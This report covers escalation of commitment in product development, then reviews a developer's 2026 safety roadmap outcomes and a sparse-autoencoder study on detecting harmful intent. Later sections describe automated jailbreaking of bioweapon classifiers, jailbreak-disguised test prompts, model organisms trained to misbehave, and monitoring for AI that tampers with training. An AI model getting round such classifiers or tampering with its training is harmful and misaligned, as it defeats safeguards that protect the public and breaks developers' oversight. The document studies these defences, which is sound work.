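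In one study, 142 people received a case about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for large trucks. About two-thirds of the participants were full-time business students, and the rest were middle managers on an executive course. An analyst's report said that the valve's financial success would depend 70% on its market share, 22% on the main competitor's response and 8% on market growth.

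Some participants decided for themselves whether to launch the valve. They were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who chose to launch became the valve's brand manager in the story. The others gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and in the story they then worked on a different project for two years.

Everyone who was still in favour of the valve or had only given opinions then received its results for those two years. Its market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that the company couldn't fix, while the market had grown faster than expected. A new analysis showed that carrying on was worth far less than the guaranteed cash from selling the equipment. Carrying on was therefore clearly a mistake, which had been uncertain in many earlier experiments because they left out this comparison.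 Biyalogorsky and colleagues set aside 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts suggested that they would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

To find out where the bias came in, they modelled how each participant revised an opinion about, say, market share:

New rating = a × new information + b × earlier rating of market share + c × earlier opinion of the whole project

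Someone who updates properly would base a new rating of market share on the earlier rating and the new information. Their earlier opinion of the whole project should add nothing, so c should be zero. But c was positive for both market share and market growth, which means that people who had liked the valve more at the outset rated both more favourably than the evidence justified. For the competitor's response, which nobody had received news about, c was not significantly different from zero. This suggests that the bias arose when people interpreted new information, rather than from a general habit of giving high ratings.

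Participants also changed how much weight they gave the three factors, although they had no new information about the factors' importance and so should have left the weights alone. For each point that someone's rating of a factor rose or fell on a nine-point scale, the weight they gave it moved about two percentage points in the same direction. They tended to give more weight to market growth, which had gone well, and less to market share, which had gone badly. When they formed a new overall opinion, they also gave extra weight to their old one, although it had already influenced the ratings they were combining.

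A company can keep people from shifting the weights in its scoring model by fixing them before the results arrive, but it's harder to stop an optimistic manager from rating a poor result as a 6 when it deserves a 3. Where the score is only one input to the decision, as it was at Hoechst, people can also return to their old opinion in the discussion afterwards.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that escalation does not require personal involvement. That seems sound, since people who had no part in the launch decision but liked the valve also kept it. The researchers also doubt that involvement is a major cause, but their evidence for this is weaker. Involved participants were more likely to carry on. After the researchers controlled for beliefs about the valve, the estimated effect of involvement was no longer statistically significant, but it had barely shrunk (from 0.85 to 0.80 in their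 statistical model). An effect of that size would roughly double the odds that somebody keeps a failing product, and a sample of about 130 people is too small to rule it out.

*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) reports a larger experiment that did find an effect of responsibility. In it, 285 business people from executive courses made decisions at three stages of a failing project. Those who were personally responsible for starting the project were generally more willing to continue it. Responsibility therefore probably makes escalation worse, even though people can escalate without it.

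If old opinions and personal responsibility are the problem, a company can let someone else decide whether to stop the project. Boulding and colleagues found that bringing in a new decision maker worked best of the five aids they tested, slightly ahead of the ready-made stopping rule.

Evidence from real decisions supports this. In a natural experiment covering 820 IT projects over four and a half years, the approval rate at a gate was higher when the same managers had also decided at the previous gate than when different managers had. Large projects that had passed one gate were also more likely than small ones to pass the next, so a developer that can't bring in new reviewers for every project might reserve them for its largest ones.

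Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend that the new decision maker be someone with no prior beliefs about the project. A deputy who attended the earlier reviews and liked the idea may have no responsibility for the project but still has the old opinion. They note that in a study of commercial lending, changing the decision maker reduced escalation without eliminating it. They also suggest making managers write down how they might be wrong, but warn that such exercises are unlikely to remove a bias that did not come from analysis.

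### Why novel projects are harder to end

Managers are also slower to stop projects they see as innovative. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to decide at each stage whether to continue a hypothetical project. Some managers had an innovative product, and others had a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing model. Both groups saw the same performance figures, which fell further below the company's targets at each stage. Managers with the innovative product were more optimistic, more committed and more likely to continue, in some cases all the way to market.

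Schmidt's dissertation has the same result, but the article probably draws on the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In the dissertation, commitment generally fell as the bad news accumulated, so managers were learning something from it. But the extra commitment to innovative products didn't fade over the three stages, and neither did the effect of personal responsibility.

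Some extra patience with novel projects is reasonable. Forecasts for an unfamiliar product are usually less reliable than forecasts for a new version of an old one, so an equally poor forecast is weaker evidence against the unfamiliar product. An innovative product may also teach the company something it can use elsewhere, even if it sells badly. The experiment can't show how much of these managers' patience was justified for such reasons. Their greater optimism about success is harder to defend, because both groups had seen the same forecasts and the forecasts kept getting worse.

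Better information has done little in tests to curb misplaced enthusiasm for projects. Schmidt varied the credibility of the source that supplied a project's figures and found no effect on commitment. Boulding and colleagues gave managers better information, and the bias hardly fell. Both results fit the evidence from the valve experiment, because people can misread figures even when the figures are good.

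Presenting the figures visually, or getting an outsider's opinion of them, has worked better. Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, gave 137 research and development managers a project that was likely to lose more and more money. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant each made the managers less likely to continue funding it, and the two together had the strongest effect. The combination worked better before the product went on sale than afterwards, which is a reason to bring in an outsider early.

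Advice helped when a credible source of information didn't, probably because managers had to interpret the source's figures themselves, whereas an adviser gave them an interpretation that they had to accept or reject openly. This is only a plausible explanation, because these were separate experiments with different cases.

### Paying people to succeed and to stop

The explanations so far all involve misjudgement, but Simester and Zhang (2010) argue in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* that managers may continue with a product they know is bad because of how the company pays them. A manager rewarded only for success has nothing to lose by carrying on with a product that few people want, but if the company also rewards stopping, it weakens the incentive to succeed.

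An example with invented numbers shows how. A manager first decides whether to work hard on a product, which costs her the equivalent of $12,000 in effort. She then learns whether demand is high or low, each of which is equally likely, and decides whether to carry on. The company can't observe her effort or the demand. It sees only whether she stopped the product and, if she didn't, whether the product succeeded. The chances of success are:

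| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| She works hard | 80% | 20% |
| She coasts | 40% | 0% |

Suppose the company pays her a $40,000 bonus for success and nothing otherwise. If she works hard and always carries on, she has a 50% chance of success on average, which is worth $20,000, or $8,000 after subtracting her effort. If she coasts, her average chance is 20%, which is also worth $8,000, so the bonus is just enough to make hard work worthwhile. But when demand is low, she carries on with the product, because a 20% chance of the bonus is worth $8,000 and stopping is worth nothing.

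The company now offers $8,000 for stopping, which makes a hard-working manager willing to stop when demand is low. But a manager who has coasted can also collect the payment by stopping the product and blaming demand. Coasting used to earn her nothing when demand was low and now earns $8,000, so its average value rises from $8,000 to $12,000. She therefore chooses to coast, because hard work is still worth only $8,000. The payment for stopping merely replaces the chance of success that a hard-working manager gives up.

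To get both hard work and honest stopping, the company has to raise the success bonus to $60,000 and the payment for stopping to $12,000. This raises the average bonus from $20,000 to $30,000 per project. Demand is low in half of all projects, so the extra $10,000 is worth paying only if continuing with a low-demand product would lose the company more than $20,000. If the loss would be smaller, the company does better to accept that some low-demand products will continue.

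In this example, a manager earns more for stopping a project than for letting it fail, but less than for succeeding. If a company treats a manager who warns early of failure as harshly as one who lets a product fail expensively, she has no reason to warn anyone. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former head of Eastman Kodak who counted a team as successful when it rightly stopped investing in an idea, and called such a project the world's fastest failure. Such praise costs little, but if it affects careers it has the same drawback as cash, because a team that has barely tried can claim a fast failure.

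The conflict depends on the manager knowing more than the company. If the company could measure demand itself, it could make the decision and wouldn't need to pay anyone for honestly stopping a project. This is another argument for independent review, besides biased judgement. Simester and Zhang's theoretical model shows that sensible companies could fund bad products for this reason, but not how many do.

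### When strict gates end good projects

In most of the experiments above, stopping was the right answer, so a manager who cancelled everything would get a perfect result. These experiments can show that a remedy makes people stop more often, but not that it makes them better at telling good projects from bad ones. The natural experiment has a similar weakness. New gatekeepers may have approved a smaller share of projects partly because they didn't understand some good ones well enough to approve them.

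*Get fat fast* (2010) explains how gates can end projects that would have succeeded. It concerns work such as software development, where teams usually underestimate the workload at the start because new tasks keep turning up. Managers also tend to overestimate how many people will be working on the project, because assembling a productive team takes longer than expected. Gates encourage companies to invest little until a project has proved itself. A small team then falls behind, the pressure drives some of its members to leave, and the rest miss the deadline for the first stage. This delays the second stage too, and managers eventually conclude that the project isn't viable.

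Suppose managers plan for five people to work for six months, or 30 person-months. The task needs 40, and because hiring is slow, only three people are at work on average. By the gate they have put in 18 person-months and done less than half the work. The project appears to have failed badly, although the idea may be sound and the original estimate was only 10 person-months too low. Seven people working from the start would have provided 42 person-months and could have finished on time.

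*Get fat fast* recommends investing slightly more at the beginning and focusing more on building the team than on containing costs. This conflicts with the usual advice to start small, and it can't be right for every project, since a company that generously staffs every doubtful idea will soon run out of people. It makes most sense where the team is likely to discover extra work along the way.

Companies with too many projects are especially likely to stop good ones too early. Most of the firms that Cooper and colleagues studied admitted to having far more projects than their resources could support, and even the best firms lacked people, time and money. When such a firm fails to stop its weak projects, its good projects are left short of staff, miss deadlines and start to look weak too. Escalation can therefore contribute to premature stopping in the same portfolio.

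A stopping rule can allow for understaffing if it covers resources as well as results. "Stop if the prototype isn't working by June" could end a project because its team never got the people it needed. "Stop if the prototype isn't working after five people have spent six months on it" avoids that problem, but it lets a weak project drag on if managers never supply the five people. A sensible rule would also set a date by which managers must either staff the project properly or end it.

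### Safety research without a sales forecast

These studies examine products and IT systems, so they apply to an AI developer's safety portfolio only by analogy, and the analogy fits some causes of escalation better than others.

Forecasts that nobody can refute are probably a bigger problem in safety research than in the phone business. Sales figures eventually show whether a forecast of two million phones was wrong, but some safety research never faces such a test. If the hypothetical lie-detector team claims that its tool will be essential for models three years from now, nobody can refute this at the first gate, and perhaps not even at the fifth. Other safety work is much easier to judge. A filter for requests about pathogens can be tested on a set of such requests, so managers can set a firm stopping rule for it. There is also evidence that sunk costs have a stronger effect in IT projects,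 and this may apply to safety research, since much of it consists of writing and testing software.

The finding that people read new evidence with bias should apply fairly well to AI developers, because the bias requires only that somebody already has an opinion. If the lie detector caught 90% of planted lies in a small model but only 55% in the developer's largest one, a manager who has always liked the project could decide that the small model is the more informative test, much as participants in the valve experiment gave more weight to market growth. A new gatekeeper would help but may be hard to find, because few people understand this research well enough to review it, and many of them will already have a view of it. The same problem applies to outside advisers, and the developer may be unwilling to show them its unreleased models.

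The incentive conflict is harder to assess. Safety researchers have no sales to earn bonuses on, but promotion, publications and reputation can have a similar effect. A team has a reason to keep going if a working lie detector would advance its members' careers but a careful demonstration that the method can't work would not. The conflict should be weaker where employers and other researchers give credit for negative results, and at least one safety team has stopped its own line of work. Those who reward negative results would still need to check that the team had made a serious attempt, just as a bonus for stopping can reward a manager who made little effort.

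The comparison is weakest for projects that survive because senior managers rescue them. A commercial product often has a launch date, other products that depend on it and an executive who has promised it to somebody, while a safety project may have none of these. When a safety project falls behind, senior managers may not meet weekly to discuss it or give it extra staff, and a product team may be waiting for its chips. Such a project could well be in greater danger of wrongful cancellation, as described in *Get fat fast*, than of escalation. A developer that adopted strict gates to curb excessive persistence might cancel its most poorly staffed safety research first and learn very little about whether the ideas were good.

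Research on escalation may be more useful for understanding how developers respond when their own products do badly on a safety test. A worrying result often arrives late, when the company has already spent most of the money and the launch is close. If the people preparing the release already think highly of the model, they may treat the result as minor and give more weight to the tests it passed. In this setting, the remedies that worked best in the experiments would be a threshold that somebody outside the launch team had set before the test, and a decision maker who had not backed the model.

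A frontier safety framework with specific thresholds resembles such a rule. But developers write their own frameworks and can usually change them, so they are in much the same position as the managers who wrote their own stopping rules and then ignored them.

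## How a published roadmap decides what continues

A roadmap goal falls due on a set date, whereas a threshold in a frontier safety framework matters only once a model reaches it. When the date arrives, somebody has to decide whether to declare the goal met, move it or drop it. Anthropic has published many of these decisions since February 2026, so outsiders can use its Frontier Safety Roadmap to see in unusual detail how a developer chooses between pieces of safety work.

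Anthropic introduced the roadmap that month when it rewrote its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026). The rewrite also removed the company's commitment to pause development. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap, report whether it achieves its goals and set new ones when it does. Taking the roadmap down would therefore break the policy. The goals themselves are not binding, and Anthropic commits only to grade its progress on them openly.

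### How Anthropic writes a goal

A full goal includes a description of the work, a target date, a test of completion and the company's level of confidence. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals the company has closed or changed, in their original wording.

The best example is the goal for red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. In February it set a target of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. To judge success, it would report on whether its own findings were more substantial in aggregate than the bounty's. It had "moderate confidence" because it had a technical plan but the research might not work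 out.

Anthropic wrote some goals more loosely. Its policy goal is to share "a set of ambitious policy proposals" by 1 July 2026, but it gave no level of confidence and no way to tell whether the proposals are ambitious enough. Its biggest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, so the result depends heavily on who grades it.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious because it "simply can't execute". The promise is narrow, since the company can still lower a goal if it changes its mind about what reduces risk or needs the staff for something more urgent. A team that is struggling to meet a goal can often find a reason of that kind too. Employees and others who see the unredacted roadmap are better placed than the public to judge whether the difficulty or the stated reason came first.

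### Twelve goals and their outcomes

Anthropic set eight goals on 19 February 2026, added two in April after choosing its security projects, and added two more in October. The table shows the goals' status on 24 November, when Anthropic had logged no changes since 19 October and the goal due on 15 December was still open.

| Goal | Original target | Changes | Outcome | Anthropic's stated reason |
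|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | None | Declared met, 2 April | It had chosen and begun two projects |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March; no further dated goal | Other internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met, 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Rule on publishing updates reworded, 10 July | Retired, 19 October | It wanted to reflect on which alignment goals work best |
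| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed early, 6 October | Its automated system matched or beat the bug bounty |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | – |
| "Eyes on everything" (monitoring of internal AI development) | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | – |
| "Leveling up across the board" (security) | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added, 19 October | Open | It is building more of its own data centres |
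| Extreme-security prototype, Phase 1 (set 2 April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", 30 September | It needed the resources for "Leveling up" |
| Provable inference prototype (set 2 April) | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | Declared met, 30 September | The old name suggested too narrow a method |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators (set 19 October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | – |
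| Policy framework on the pace of AI development (set 19 October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | – |

Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals, declaring six met and retiring one. A success rate of six out of seven would overstate its progress, because it could meet three of those six goals by choosing projects, writing a report or publishing a document.

The data-retention goal was one of these. Many business customers have an agreement under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic said it would analyse the problem and set new roadmap goals based on the analysis. In the details underneath, it committed only to publishing a new goal within six weeks or announcing that it wasn't doing so. It finished the report three days early and then announced that there would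 be no new goal, so it met the terms in the details but not the promise in the summary. The work may well have continued at full speed, since the company said it was undertaking a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, but outsiders no longer had a date by which to expect anything.

Anthropic can similarly drop its new goal on the pace of AI development. It will either publish a proposal by 15 January or explain why it decided not to.

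The policy roadmap was another goal that Anthropic could meet by publishing something. On 8 July, a week after the target date, the company recorded that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal and said it would set a replacement. It did so on 19 October, so the policy heading had no open goal for more than three months.

### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic met the red-teaming goal almost three months early by building an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The company compared the system's results with those of bug bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The system and the human participants tried to get the same eight questions answered against each of three generations of classifier, which allowed 24 comparisons. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other.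 It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is the most convincing result on the roadmap, because Anthropic said what it would compare long before it had the answer. The result is still narrower than the original goal, which was to match the participants' collective ability. The best entry for each question is a fair measure of that ability if the only concern is the single worst leak. But hundreds of people may find many different kinds of jailbreak between them, and a defender wants to know about all of them. A system with one excellent attack per question could win every comparison and still miss most of that variety. Anthropic judged that its findings were also more substantial in aggregate, and it plans to publish more detail.

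The comparison Anthropic reported has two smaller gaps. It used only the company's biological weapons classifiers, although the original goal also covered chemical weapons. The 24 pairings also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because a trick that gets past one generation of classifier may well get past the next.

### The security moonshots

Anthropic uses "moonshot" for ambitious security research that may not work. In February it listed seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system that would let its own researchers use models without touching the underlying files. By 2 April it had picked two projects. One was from the list, a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security. The other was a new addition called provable inference, a way of proving that an answer came from a particular model, so that the company would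 notice if an attacker had secretly altered it. Anthropic gave no public reason for passing over the other six candidates.

Anthropic set a public deadline of 15 May for Phase 1 of the extreme-security project, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. It planned to decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing Phase 1 and warned that it might then deprioritise the project.

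On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted the resources for "Leveling up across the board", a large effort to harden its ordinary security, which it judged would have greater safety benefits. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks, one of the ideas in the project, would be feasible within one or two years.

This is the clearest case on the roadmap of one safety project losing resources to another. Ranking projects by value per hour of staff time could easily have led to the same choice, and Anthropic may have done this privately, but it published no scores and didn't say how many people it moved. Outsiders also can't tell whether the team would have met the May deadline if everyone had stayed.

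The project made more progress than its postponement might suggest. Phase 1 required only an inventory and estimates, but by October the team had built a working prototype and started putting some of the controls into everyday use. Anthropic also planned to run models in isolated environments soon. That may be much easier than moving all its research onto isolated networks, but the company was evidently more optimistic than in May. If managers had cancelled the project in May because of their doubts, they might never have learned that part of the idea was practical.

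The prototype largely lacked the "commensurate physical security controls" that Anthropic had said it would include. In October, Anthropic admitted that it had not focused on these, "in favor of other work", but claimed to have "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. That claim is fair only if physical security doesn't count as substantive, and it probably should count in a project meant to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to another roadmap goal, "Leveling up", which isn't due until July 2027.

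The provable inference team also delivered a prototype, which runs on Anthropic's live systems. While building it, the team began signing all the company's internal model traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which is hard to interpret. It has since renamed the work "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to be confident that nobody has tampered with a model's output. That may be right, but the new name drops "provable", the most demanding word in the original goal.

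### The retired alignment goal

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its model to have. The alignment goal was to make the company's checks against this document more complete and systematic by 1 October 2026. Anthropic retired it 18 days after that date. Anthropic had written the goal in several parts, and their outcomes differed:

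| What Anthropic set out to do | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution in line with the one used in training | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | Ran the check, then stopped doing it routinely |
| Assess Claude's behaviour systematically | Done, with results reported for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests reveal | Interpretability evidence in all recent model reports, but nothing on how much it added |
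| "Thoroughly" red-team its own alignment arguments | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Red-teaming an alignment argument means trying to show that it is wrong. Anthropic did this partly with model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave so they can see whether the usual tests catch the misbehavior. In February, the company had been highly confident about the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and only moderately confident about the parts that did. By its own account, interpretability then became an important part of the assessments, while the red-teaming fell short. The company didn't say why. An explanation would have been useful, because without thorough red-teaming it is hard to know how far to trust the other assessments.

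Anthropic had already changed this goal once. In February it said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. From 10 July, it counted the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new version. If the company finished a new constitution in January and first deployed a model trained on it in June, the February wording, read plainly, would require publication by April, but under the July wording the public could wait until September. Anthropic called this a clarification, though the change also gave the company more time. The change is defensible, since a draft that hasn't shaped any model in use doesn't affect anyone yet.

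When Anthropic retired the goal, it said it wanted to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment and would publish more of its thinking. This could be a good decision, because a badly chosen target can push researchers into producing whatever satisfies it, and nothing in the update suggests that Anthropic cut its alignment research. But on the same day, Anthropic replaced its policy goal with two new ones and put nothing dated under the alignment heading.

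Some alignment work is still on the roadmap in other forms. Anthropic continues to promise public updates of the constitution within 90 days, and "Eyes on everything", due in January 2027, includes monitoring for people or AI systems that tamper with training. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic also lists systematic alignment assessments among its plans for when AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. It thinks this could happen as soon as early 2027, and still states in its roadmap that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by then. Anthropic withdrew its only dated alignment goal a few months before it might need the result.

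### Stopping a check that finds nothing

Anthropic said it no longer routinely checks its training data because the check had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent check of another sample flagged nothing.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how likely the check was to catch a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the training data seriously conflicts with the constitution. If the check would catch such a conflict eight times out of ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would catch one only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 18%.

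The catch rate may not have been very high. Anthropic designed the check to search a sample for "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude could detect. If a reviewer examines 1,000 random examples and finds no bad ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 bad examples in a set of ten million. And if Claude has misunderstood one of its principles, it may well overlook training examples that contain the same misunderstanding. A developer can measure the catch rate by planting bad examples and counting how many the check flags, much as developers use model organisms to test the behavioural assessments. Anthropic's public update doesn't mention such a test or give the size of the sample.

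The case for stopping is still fairly good. The existing reviews were catching problems, so the new check seems to have duplicated them, using people and computing power that could do other work. The main argument against stopping is that a backup always looks redundant until the original fails.

Anthropic had recently found a previously unnoticed gap in its own safeguards, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The gap lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but said it made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. In February it hadn't considered these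 platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low".

A missing filter is a different problem from bad training data, so the incident doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to stop the check. But it shows that a company can miss a problem for a long time because it isn't looking in the right place. One compromise is to repeat the check at fixed intervals or whenever the training process changes substantially. Anthropic has repeated it once, but hasn't published a schedule or said what would prompt another check.

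### Whether public goals force anything

Anthropic expects its public goals to act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. It argues that safety goals often need help from several parts of the company, sometimes involve sacrifices and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A public date gives the project's leader a stronger case when asking another department for engineers.

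Anthropic's evidence comes from its earlier policy, which it says spurred it to develop better classifiers for its ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, 2026). It activated these safeguards and security measures, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. But Anthropic had treated them as a requirement for launching certain models, so late safety work could delay a product. Because no launch depends on a roadmap goal, the ASL-3 case is evidence for a stronger kind of pressure than the roadmap applies.

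The blogger thezvi objects more broadly, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and that readers have to trust Anthropic because it can change the contents at any time. Williams and Freund are more positive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are and how much progress it is making. They also suggest that Anthropic strengthen the roadmap by committing to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its goals. A team whose staffing fell below that minimum could then point to a broken commitment before any deadline was missed.

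The outcomes so far partly support the forcing-function claim. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days before its deadline and both moonshot goals on the day they were due. The deadlines could explain that timing, but so could managers accurately predicting when the work would be ready. The red-teaming team finished so early that the date probably made little difference.

The other evidence is less favourable. Anthropic decided that a new dated goal wouldn't help with data retention, and it moved the May deadline for the extreme-security project once it wanted the resources elsewhere, though in that case they went to another safety goal. The roadmap was supposed to protect safety work from commercial priorities, but Anthropic hasn't published an example of a goal taking precedence over one, though this may have happened in private.

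### A company that grades itself

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under the policy, outsiders review the company's compliance about once a year, but Anthropic limits that review to its main procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company published an update about red-teaming without assessing the quality of the red-teaming.

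Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, though a missed goal probably wouldn't count as a breach. The official responsible for the policy must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to it, but Anthropic doesn't define how much is sufficient.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. The report must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The last one came out in mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027 and should cover the retired alignment goal. Readers can then check whether Anthropic counts that goal as missed.

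Outsiders have begun to examine some of the company's safety claims, though so far mostly on other subjects. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings on its risks and practices. The METR employees might be able to find out how thorough the alignment red-teaming was, if they choose to examine it.

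Anthropic has been more candid in grading itself than a cynic would expect. It disclosed that it had neglected physical security in its prototype and done less alignment red-teaming than it had intended, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. thezvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's reports, but the August one surprised him. He concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, unless the company was leaving out the worst, it was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

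### Dated safety goals at other developers

Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, hopes that other developers will publish their own goals. Frameworks offer a precedent, although they needn't contain dates. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

Other developers have set deadlines for individual pieces of safety work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic and eleven other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether each company had published its framework by then.

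OpenAI's best-known dated goal, announced in July 2023, was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Anthropic's alignment goal was far less ambitious, since it consisted mostly of checks that the company was already carrying out in some form. That made it easier for outsiders to compare each part of the goal with the results. If a company aims to solve alignment by 2027 and fails, outsiders may never learn which parts of the work went well unless it also publishes smaller goals along the way.

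Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they will embed outside evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that by October Anthropic had METR's staff in its offices and had described the terms of their access, while OpenAI had not yet presented a plan. Anthropic's separate goal for 15 December is a proposal on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.

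## How negative results end a line of safety research

Anthropic dropped its training-data check after a clean result, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a larger decision in 2025, when its own evidence led it to turn away from sparse autoencoders, the method that had dominated its research the year before. In April 2024, the team had said its two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team has published its experiments, its reasons and much of the argument that followed, so outsiders can examine this decision far more closely than most.

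### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model turns each word or part of a word it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Many researchers think this is because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, and that each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list.

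A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much simpler network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum:

activations ≈ (z₁ × d₁) + (z₂ × d₂) + (z₃ × d₃) + …

Each d is a direction from a dictionary that may hold tens of thousands, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current word. Training pushes the sum towards the original activations but penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the z's are zero for any given word. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find, so researchers look at the texts in which a direction is strongest and try to name it. One direction in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of SAEs, seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Researchers' most ambitious hope was a complete list of the concepts inside a model, including dangerous ones that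 nobody had thought to look for.

A linear probe is cruder. A researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that don't, then fits one weight (w) to each activation (a):

score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + b

A high score means the property is probably present. Probes take little compute to train and run, but the researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

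### Choosing a practical test

For much of 2024, the team judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations while using few directions. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he didn't think he had learned much from the first half of 2024. The team had found designs that reduced the error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Researchers also had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with. A smaller error therefore always looked like progress, and no result would have counted as failure.

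The team then reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, they should already make something possible that simpler methods didn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the team members who reported the results in 2025, wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and that gave SAEs a fair chance. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

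The researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses every activation can easily pick up accidental patterns, such as a difference in punctuation between two datasets, but a probe restricted to a few meaningful directions should be less likely to.

### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, kept 1,014 similar ones for validation, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets.

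The researchers made the task harder by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks, using four in the training data and two different ones in the final test. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used different versions of these, such as asking for the text to be repeated in capital letters. A detector that had only memorised alarming words or familiar jailbreaks would do badly.

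The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE direction | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
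| About 20 SAE directions | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.048 below the ordinary probe |

The prediction failed where the team most expected it to hold. The last row suggests this was partly because the rebuilt activations had lost some information about harmful intent, which had little effect until the prompts became unfamiliar.

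The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained on real conversations, so it trained some on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The team tried several versions of the extra training and found little difference between them.

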